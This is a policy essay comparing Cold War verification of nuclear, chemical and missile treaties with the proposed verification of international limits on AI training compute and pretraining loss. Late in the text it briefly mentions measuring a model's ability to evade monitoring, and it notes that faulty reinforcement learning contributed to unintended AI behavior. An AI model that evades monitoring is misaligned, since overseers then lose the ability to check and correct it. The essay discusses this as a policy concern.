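Soviet version: *M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*

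A 1-kiloton test would have a magnitude of 3.65 by the first formula and 4.2 by the second. The gap mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. Formulas that seismologists derived decades later give such a test a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site, so even the Soviet scientists had underestimated the signal at the site Washington most wanted to monitor.

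The table shows the floor from 1958 to today. The 1962 figure comes from the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), and the 1969 figure comes from a study by seismologists from ten countries, which Console (2025) summarizes in *The GSE Story*. The latest figure comes from a statement by Robert Floyd, head of the organization that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network (CTBTO, 2026).

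| Date | Monitoring system | Estimated floor for underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Existing seismographs | 20 kilotons |
| 1958 | Proposed network of 170 stations | 5 kilotons |
| 1959 | The same proposed network, after new tests | 20 kilotons |
| 1962 | Western stations outside the Soviet Union | Magnitude 4.75, for detection only |
| 1969 | Proposed network of 50 to 100 good stations | 10 kilotons worldwide, less in most regions |
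| 2026 | International Monitoring System | 0.5 kilotons |

American experts in the early 1960s thought that a seismic magnitude of 4.75 corresponded to an explosion of about 20 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, it later turned out to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons. Some of the apparent progress since then came from correcting estimates that were too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network proposed in 1958, which was never built, would have been about ten times as sensitive as its designers expected.

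Decoupling also proved harder and less effective than the theory suggested. An American program planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a small 100-ton test, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction. The best result on record is a 70-fold reduction in a salt dome, and in hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). That is still a large reduction, so the Americans were right to raise the problem, but for several years negotiators had to argue over an untested figure.

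### Three inspections or seven

By 1962, better records had cut the American estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. American officials expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unexplained. The United States lowered its demand for on-site inspections from 20 a year in 1960 to seven in February 1963. According to a Time chronology, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961, saying the West wanted to send spies, and then returned to two or three.

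Arithmetic shows how much the remaining gap mattered. Suppose there were 12 unexplained events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one event was a secret test, seven inspections would have a 58% chance of including it, and three would have a 25% chance. But a country developing a new weapon usually needs several tests. If four of the 12 events were tests, seven inspections would have a 99% chance of including at least one, and three would have a 75% chance.

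Inspectors might still have searched the wrong place. Under one Soviet proposal, they could have searched only 200 square kilometers around an event's estimated location. When the United States set off a 3-kiloton device in New Mexico in 1961, the seismic estimate was so far off that the real site would have been outside that area. Even so, a government planning a series of tests would have run a serious risk of exposure under either number.

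The number of inspections was probably not the only obstacle. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed on inspection procedures and treaty language. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have passed a comprehensive ban even if the Soviet Union had accepted the US number. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain instead signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which covered the atmosphere, space and the sea. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty did not require on-site inspections because it left out underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

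Seismologists found a good way to identify explosions just as the negotiations ended. They discovered that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are, on average, more than six times as large. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what Washington had wanted in 1963, but governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996.

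### Joint technical work before a treaty

Even an agreed limit was hard to check without data from the other side's territory. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the treaty stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Geology helped prolong those arguments, because explosions of the same size produced different seismic magnitudes at different sites. By the later formulas, a magnitude of 6.1 corresponded to a legal 150-kiloton test at the main Soviet site but to about 470 kilotons in Nevada. Analysts knew they had to correct for this but could not agree on how much.

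Direct measurements helped settle the matter. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the Soviet test site, before either government was ready to do so officially. Two years later, American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The 1974 treaty took effect in 1990 with stronger verification rules.

The longest joint effort was the Group of Scientific Experts, which a disarmament conference in Geneva set up in July 1976. It brought together seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries to design a worldwide monitoring system, although there was no test-ban treaty for the system to serve. Console describes how the group tested its designs in three large trials:

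- In 1984, stations sent short summaries of the signals they recorded, mostly over the telegraph links that weather services used.
- In 1991, they sent full recordings to experimental data centers in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States.
- In 1995, the group began running a prototype of a single international data center.

The work let the group improve its design as technology advanced. In the 1970s, stations exchanged bulletins by telex at 80 bits a second. The 1991 trial handled about 3 megabytes a day, and today's network handles about 36 gigabytes. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, they already had a seismic network that scientists from rival countries had designed and tested together. This probably saved years of argument, though the group could not have made governments want a treaty. The group had long mandates and could choose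 its own leaders, and national laboratories paid for most of the work.

### Why a better network did not bring the treaty into force

The International Monitoring System now has 307 of its planned 337 facilities in operation. They detect seismic waves, sound in the air and ocean, and radioactive material in the air. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to an earlier statement by the CTBTO. A violator also has to worry about more than the network's 0.5-kiloton floor. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that a country in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay under 1 kiloton to keep its risk of detection below 10%, even with perfect decoupling.

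The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not taken effect, 30 years after countries began signing it. 44 named countries must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed 67 in favor (USIS's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999)). Opponents doubted that small or hidden tests could be detected, but they also argued that the United States could not be sure of its aging weapons without testing them, and that the treaty would do little to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Former defense secretary James Schlesinger objected that it would last forever, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Better seismometers would not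 have resolved any of these other objections. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* adds that the vote also reflected two years of partisan conflict over the treaty.

The standard of proof had also risen. In 1960 the United States proposed a ban that would have allowed underground tests below what it believed were 20 kilotons. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so some prohibited tests will always be too small to detect. After the network improved, critics focused on extremely small tests, as in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Witnesses who supported the treaty in 1999 thought that tests too small to detect would have little military value. The two sides mostly agreed on what the instruments could detect but disagreed on how much uncertainty to accept.

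A current dispute shows how hard it is to settle an accusation about a test below the monitoring network's 0.5-kiloton floor. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret decoupled test on June 22, 2020, which China denies. The network recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart that day, both far below the floor. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that one signal had features consistent with an explosion but that an earthquake could also have produced them. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75. By the formula for the old Soviet site, that would be an ordinary explosion of about 5 tonnes, or a test of 110 to 220 tonnes if decoupling in rock had weakened the signal 20- to 40-fold. These figures are rough because the rock at the Chinese site is different. The recording alone cannot settle the question, and satellite images did not settle it either,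 according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would let members request an on-site inspection, but only once it is in force. The governments that most distrust each other therefore have to ratify it before they can use inspections to check their suspicions. Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026. They still have no legal right to carry out a real inspection. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends a voluntary alternative that a senior American official proposed in 2023. Under this proposal, the United States, Russia and China would bring radiation detectors to each other's test sites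 to confirm that permitted experiments there stay within the rules.

### Counting missiles from space and on the ground

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. To verify them, they relied on national technical means, mainly satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside, so the agreement limited launchers. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew while they kept to the limit. Better software could similarly undermine a cap on training compute by letting developers train more capable models within the cap.

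The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet Union had refused 20 inspections a year in the early 1960s but accepted hundreds over the life of the treaty, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the arms race. The change did not depend on new instruments, since inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles.

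Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later concluded that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge throughout. American intelligence had detected the alleged violation without inspectors, but five years of accusations did not persuade Russia to give up the missile.

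New START let inspectors choose a deployed missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and 2020. The methods still worked when the treaty expired, but inspections had stopped because of the pandemic, and Russia had refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

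Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center, and found nothing seriously wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search undeclared sites. They soon found a large secret program to enrich uranium. It had used buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had no authority to enter.

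Iraq had relied mainly on giant electromagnets to enrich uranium, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few outside analysts had expected anyone to use it again. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks taking the magnets away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The evidence included satellite images and a defector's account, but inspectors could follow it up only because Iraq had been defeated and could not keep them out for long.

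The failure led to better tools and broader rights for inspectors. From 1996 the IAEA routinely used environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories analyze the dust. A single particle a few thousandths of a millimeter across can show how far someone has enriched uranium, and such particles are very hard to clean away. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and let inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

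Sampling can show that a declaration is wrong without showing why. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said the particles had come in on imported equipment, and later analysis supported that explanation for most of them. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during political disputes.

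In North Korea, laboratory analysis revealed a discrepancy in the country's plutonium declaration but could not stop the weapons program. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but in 1992 the IAEA's analysis of plutonium samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two sites that might hold waste from the undeclared separations. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After more than a decade of negotiations and broken agreements, it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

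### How centrifuges made enrichment easier to hide

Natural uranium is mostly a form that cannot sustain the reaction in a bomb, and enrichment raises the share of the form that can. In the first decades of the nuclear age, the leading enrichment method was gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The compressors use enormous amounts of electricity and give off a lot of heat. The first large diffusion building, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was about 800 meters long and covered 18 hectares. In the 1950s, American analysts estimated the output of Soviet nuclear plants partly from the power lines that served them.

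Centrifuges separate the gas by spinning it and need far less power. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Diffusion takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and modern centrifuges about 50. A large commercial plant that produces 7.5 million units a year would therefore need

7.5 million × 2,400 / 8,760 hours ≈ 2,050 megawatts with diffusion,

7.5 million × 50 / 8,760 hours ≈ 43 megawatts with centrifuges.

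The first figure is the output of two large nuclear reactors, while a small town can use as much as the second. A secret military plant can be far smaller than either. Centrifuge plants can also start small because operators add machines in modules. The plants give off too little heat to stand out among other industrial buildings.

In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. Governments and private analysts had photographed the site from space for years, but the outside world had not known about the centrifuges, which were inside an existing building. By contrast, American, British and French intelligence exposed Iran's underground plant at Fordow in 2009, before it began operating.

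Investigators had to rely more on parts, shipments and people to find enrichment plants. In 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge components to Libya, which helped persuade Libya to abandon its weapons program. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to let inspectors monitor its production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years. If inspectors know how many machines a country has made, they can look for any that are missing from its declared plants.

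A chip registry would work the same way, and the monitoring of Iran's centrifuges shows how it can fail. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran reduced inspectors' access in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022. The IAEA had taken years to establish how many centrifuges Iran had made, but its count became unreliable within months. The agency said it had lost track of the number and could not fully reconstruct the record.

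### Chemical weapons and flexible plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Each must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them, and destroy both under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals on the Convention's lists or make large amounts of certain other chemicals. Inspectors visit some of these civilian plants.

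The Chemical Weapons Convention has been one of the most successful disarmament treaties for declared weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of it by July 2023. But they could confirm only the destruction of what governments had declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of military action. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors then spent a decade asking about gaps in the declaration. Their samples contained traces of substances Syria had not declared, and Syria changed its account many times without resolving most of the questions. OPCW investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks after Syria joined. As in Iraq,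 inspectors gained broad access only after a political upheaval, when the government fell in December 2024. The following year, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the program, about four times the number Syria had declared.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that member's territory, at short notice and with no right of refusal. No member has ever done so. A government that requests one may reveal its intelligence sources, invite retaliation or be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The longer members go without using challenge inspections, the more dramatic the first request will be. Frequent, ordinary inspections avoid this problem, which is a reason to make AI inspections routine from the start.

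Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so it already covered Novichoks, but they were not on the lists of chemicals that members must declare. In November 2019 members voted to add them, along with another family of nerve agents. These were the first additions since governments agreed on the lists in the early 1990s.

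Changes in the chemical industry make routine inspections less informative. Older weapons plants were often large and dedicated to one purpose. Many modern civilian plants use the same equipment to make different products in turn, and newer equipment can fit into less space. An inspector can confirm what such a plant is making during a visit, but must rely on records and samples to learn what it made last month. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year at more than 4,000 eligible plants, an average of one visit per plant every 16 years or more. It visits riskier plants more often, but rules based on a plant's size or output become less useful as smaller plants become more capable.

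### How far the comparison with AI goes

This history gives some support to the hope that verification tools will catch up, but progress was slow and often followed a failure. The size of the smallest detectable underground test fell 40-fold between 1958 and 2026, or about 5% a year on average. If software tripled in efficiency every year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall 40-fold in 3.4 years, or in 5.7 years at the lower estimate of 1.9-fold a year. Seismologists also had a fixed target, because the energy a useful test releases depends on physics and did not fall with each new generation of bombs.

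Uranium enrichment is a closer match for a fixed AI capability. Centrifuges cut the power needed about 48-fold, but they took decades to replace gaseous diffusion. If software improves threefold a year and chips improve by 49% a year, the power needed to train a model of fixed capability would fall by the same factor in about two and a half years. Verifiers would have far less time to switch from looking for large buildings to tracking machines and suppliers. The history is more encouraging for an agreement that covers only the largest training runs, because those runs are still growing.

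Late detection also did less harm with weapons than it would with AI. Iraq worked on enrichment for about a decade without building a bomb, so inspectors could end the program despite discovering it years late. Weapons are also easier to verify as destroyed. Inspectors can watch a missile being crushed or a tank of nerve agent being emptied, and although South Africa dismantled its six bombs in secret, the IAEA could later account for their uranium. Deletion of a trained model is harder to verify because a violator could keep the model by hiding a single copy.

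AI chips resemble chemical plants more than missiles, because nearly all do legitimate work and their owners can switch them to a new task within minutes. But inspectors could count advanced chips at the few factories that make them, which they could never do with the chemical industry's reactors and pipes.

Verification methods are also much easier to test for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. In 1958 experts had to plan a worldwide monitoring network using data from a single explosion, and the argument over decoupling continued for years because a realistic experiment was so expensive. AI engineers can stage a mock violation in their own data center, disguise it as well as they can, and repeat the trial with different monitoring equipment the next week. These trials could settle many arguments about declared sites, but they could not show whether inspectors would find a secret one.

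Shih and colleagues, who include American and Chinese researchers, have proposed that the two countries develop verification methods through research both sides trust. The Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent because it worked without waiting for a treaty. But it took 20 years, and AI researchers would have to produce usable results in a small fraction of that time. They would also need to publish their error rates and failed trials, because in 1959 scientists on each side used gaps in the data to defend what their government already wanted.

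## Keeping an agreement up to date as AI changes

How quickly verification weakens depends partly on what an agreement covers. If it only sets a compute threshold, better software and cheaper chips will keep making that threshold less effective. If it also slows those trends, inspectors get more time, but the restrictions affect more people. The agreement MIRI drafted in November 2025 is meant to slow both trends.

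### What MIRI's draft would control

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP, and requires clusters bigger than 16 H100s to be registered. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and control exports of chips and chipmaking supplies. It would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

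These limits are consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day, so an unregistered cluster of that size would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could ignore such clusters unless violators linked many of them together.

The ban would already cover some fairly ordinary models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model would need. They also expected that models trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

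Magic's unusually efficient 2026 run suggests that this expectation was right. The run produced a model that matched the base version of a leading open model, using roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the banned amount. It would still have needed approval under the draft, so officials could have refused it if they had known how efficient the method was.

### Lowering the thresholds

To hold capability constant, negotiators would have to lower a threshold as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold for the ban would fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years, and the threshold for monitoring would fall from 10^22 to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

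The table shows who would then be covered. It uses an H100 rental price of $3 an hour. The developer counts are invented for illustration, with 100 developers a year exceeding 10^24 FLOP and five times as many for each tenfold reduction in that threshold.

| Threshold | H100s needed for 100 days | Rental cost | Developers above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban today, 10^24 | 290 | $2.1 million | 100 |
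| Ban after five years, 4 × 10^21 | 1.2 | $8,600 | 4,600 |
| Monitoring today, 10^22 | 2.9 | $21,000 | 2,500 |
| Monitoring after five years, 4 × 10^19 | 0.01 | $86 | 116,000 |

A run of 4 × 10^19 FLOP could train a model with 125 million parameters on 55 billion tokens, which is a reasonable student project. Officials could not examine 116,000 such projects a year in any detail. Cheaper chips would also cut the costs in the table to about a seventh over the five years, so even more people would train models.

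The rule becomes impractical at about the point where a single chip is enough to break it. An H100 running for a year performs 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. With efficiency tripling each year, the ban's threshold would fall to that level in four years. A registry of clusters would then no longer be enough, because inspectors would have to watch individual chips. About a year and a half later, a good gaming card would also be enough to break the rule.

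If the draft's research limits cut efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the ban would take almost 11 years to reach what one H100 can do in a year. With gains of 1.9-fold, the lowest of the earlier estimates, it would take about seven. Even partly effective research limits could therefore keep the agreement practical for years longer, and the draft's controls on chip production would reduce the number of chips inspectors had to watch.

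A compute threshold can start to look too high within months. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but within six months of the law taking effect, the company was recommending 10^25 for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later explained that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish also said that the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules.

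*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, calls this bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute, noting that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter pointed out in reply that Anthropic said "most", so its strongest models may have used more. Even so, some models at or near the frontier evidently need no site larger than the 36-megawatt one described earlier. If developers can advance the frontier without using a whole gigawatt campus, the growth of such campuses is less reassuring.

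Applying the lower threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic recommends, would spare students and startups. This would work less well in an agreement between rival states, because a government could run a secret project through a small company or a university.

### Whether a compute cap slows efficiency research

Researchers need chips to develop better methods, so a cap on training might slow the software progress that undermines the cap, but the evidence for this is mixed.

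In 2025 Peter Barnett, who coauthored MIRI's draft, cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a very strict compute cap, such as the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a cap. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago distinguished innovations that help models of any size from those that help only large ones. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is an example of the second kind. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew.

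The team added several innovations to a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, and estimated how much compute each one saved. Three that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. By contrast, Josephson credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and estimates that innovations of this kind account for perhaps 99% of all efficiency gains. The team did not test its classification at several scales, so the 99% is a rough judgment based mostly on published work.

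Both findings could be right, because Barnett counted innovations and Josephson weighted them by their effect. But an innovation that is valuable at large scale can still be discovered at small scale. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reports training its larger model on eight chips in three and a half days, using about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is far below MIRI's monitoring threshold, and still below it after the threshold is lowered to account for five years of progress. A cap would not have prevented the invention, but it would have kept developers from learning how well the transformer works in very large models and from benefiting from it.

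Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. MIRI's draft would cover many of those experiments, because it would require approval above 10^22 FLOP, which a hundred H100s reach in about three days.

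A cap on the size of each run would still allow smaller experiments and would not limit how many a laboratory can do. A registered cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^21 FLOP every 42 minutes. If AI systems can design and interpret such runs, they could search for improvements much faster than human researchers did. McCandlish expects AI-led research to speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. A cap would therefore probably slow efficiency research, especially the search for methods that need large models, but would not come close to stopping it.

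That is the main reason MIRI's draft limits research separately, and these limits are the hardest part of the draft to verify. Scher and colleagues propose legal prohibitions backed by interviews and whistleblowers, but an efficiency experiment on a few chips looks like ordinary programming, and the result may be a short piece of code. The limits would also affect useful work. A method that trains a model with a tenth of the compute helps a violator, but also a hospital or university that can't afford a large cluster. A scientist may not know before doing the research how the result will be used.

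The draft has other drawbacks, which its authors acknowledge. It would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and investors, end the US lead in AI and risk exposing secrets through inspections. They also see some danger that authoritarian governments would exploit the controls, but think it is smaller than on the current path.

### Limits that follow the frontier, and limits based on tests

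An agreement could instead tie its threshold to the largest known training run, for example by covering any run at least a tenth as large. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that the number of covered models would then stay manageable. But the agreement would no longer limit any fixed level of capability. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while training efficiency triples, then a year from now, a model as capable as one at today's threshold will need only a fifteenth of the new threshold's compute.

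A frontier-based threshold also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. It assumes that this run produces the most capable model, but a company with unusually efficient methods could build that model with less than a tenth of its largest rival's compute. Under a pause, there would be no moving frontier for the threshold to follow.

Capability tests address the danger more directly. A rule might apply to any model that can break into a well-defended network or do most of an AI researcher's job, however little compute it took to train. But the tests would need to be replaced regularly. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Inspectors also can't test a model until someone has trained it. That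 may be soon enough to stop its release, but a state that wanted the model for secret use would already have it.

### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

As a compromise, an agreement could limit pretraining loss. Like a FLOP count, loss is a number, but it measures how well the training worked. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, the same limit covers both the old and new runs, so negotiators would not need to lower it each time efficiency improved, as they would with a limit on compute.

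Pachocki argued for such limits at OpenAI in November 2026. Under his proposal, AI companies would agree on levels of perplexity and other measurements that they promise not to pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

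Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

First, a limit on loss could stop the wrong model, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, Kaplan pointed out that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A loss limit would therefore also need revising as developers got more out of reinforcement learning.

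Kaplan also argued that companies could make their loss look worse while barely weakening the finished model. For example, a developer might keep most computer code out of the pretraining data and add it in a later training stage. The pretrained model would do badly at predicting code, but the finished one might program just as well.

Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could find better ways to train while the limit was in place. Progress might then jump when it was lifted.

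Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this list suggests, because Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover more of the danger, but they bring back the difficulties of capability testing. The gaming objection is the most serious for an arms control agreement, because a state that wants to break a limit will use any easy way to change the number, while a company that shares the limit's goal may follow its intent.

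### Whether a rival state could check the number

Another government could not reproduce OpenAI's published figures, because outsiders can't see the company code used as the test text. Different companies also divide text into tokens differently, which affects the result. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are

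200 / 250 = 0.8 and 200 / 200 = 1.0.

That difference is about as large as the whole improvement OpenAI reported from GPT-3.5 to its newest models. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both, so this problem is easy to solve.

Rivals could use a sealed room, like the one in Cankaya's monitoring plan, to measure a model's loss without exchanging secrets. The developer would give the verifier a hash of the pretrained model, and the verifier would then bring in text written after training ended. Computers from both sides would calculate the loss on that text, and the only result to leave the room would be whether the model had passed the limit. Running a 400-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly half an hour of work for one H100.

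Unlike in an ordinary test, the developer wants a bad score. It could submit a weaker model, or one it had trained to predict certain kinds of text poorly. Inspectors would need evidence that the submitted model was a stage in building the one in use, which they might get by repeating some of the training steps between the two. If the developer mixed pretraining with reinforcement learning, there might be no clear stage to test.

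The test also would not reveal a model that the developer never declared. A government would still have to track chips and look for secret sites, so a loss limit would only supplement checks on compute. It could help the government decide whether a declared run that used little compute deserves closer attention.

Outside evaluators could check much more if they worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The US and China are unlikely to give each other's experts such access. The division of compute may be the easiest of the three for rivals to verify, because inspectors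 could compare the reported figures with chip counts and network logs.

### Who decides when to change the rules

MIRI's draft would let the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. It would give control to an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China, partly so that the rules can change quickly. Larger groups can be very slow, as the long wait to update the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists showed.

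Two governments could still easily disagree about how much to lower a threshold. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.9-fold to a rumored tenfold, which would justify a cut of between about half and nine-tenths after one year. The country with the best methods would have the strongest evidence for a large cut but also the least reason to share it. A loose limit would let it train better models than its rival while obeying the rules, and sharing the evidence could also spread its methods.

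The parties could instead agree in advance that the threshold falls by a fixed proportion each year unless both vote to change it. A government that wanted to delay would then need its rival's consent. But the schedule could be wrong, and if it was too strict, it would block harmless training because of a forecast made years earlier. A joint team could improve the forecast by retraining small models each year with the latest public methods, much as Patel and Han did for 2019 to 2025. The team would miss any methods that companies and governments kept secret, so each side would probably still suspect that the other knew a better one.
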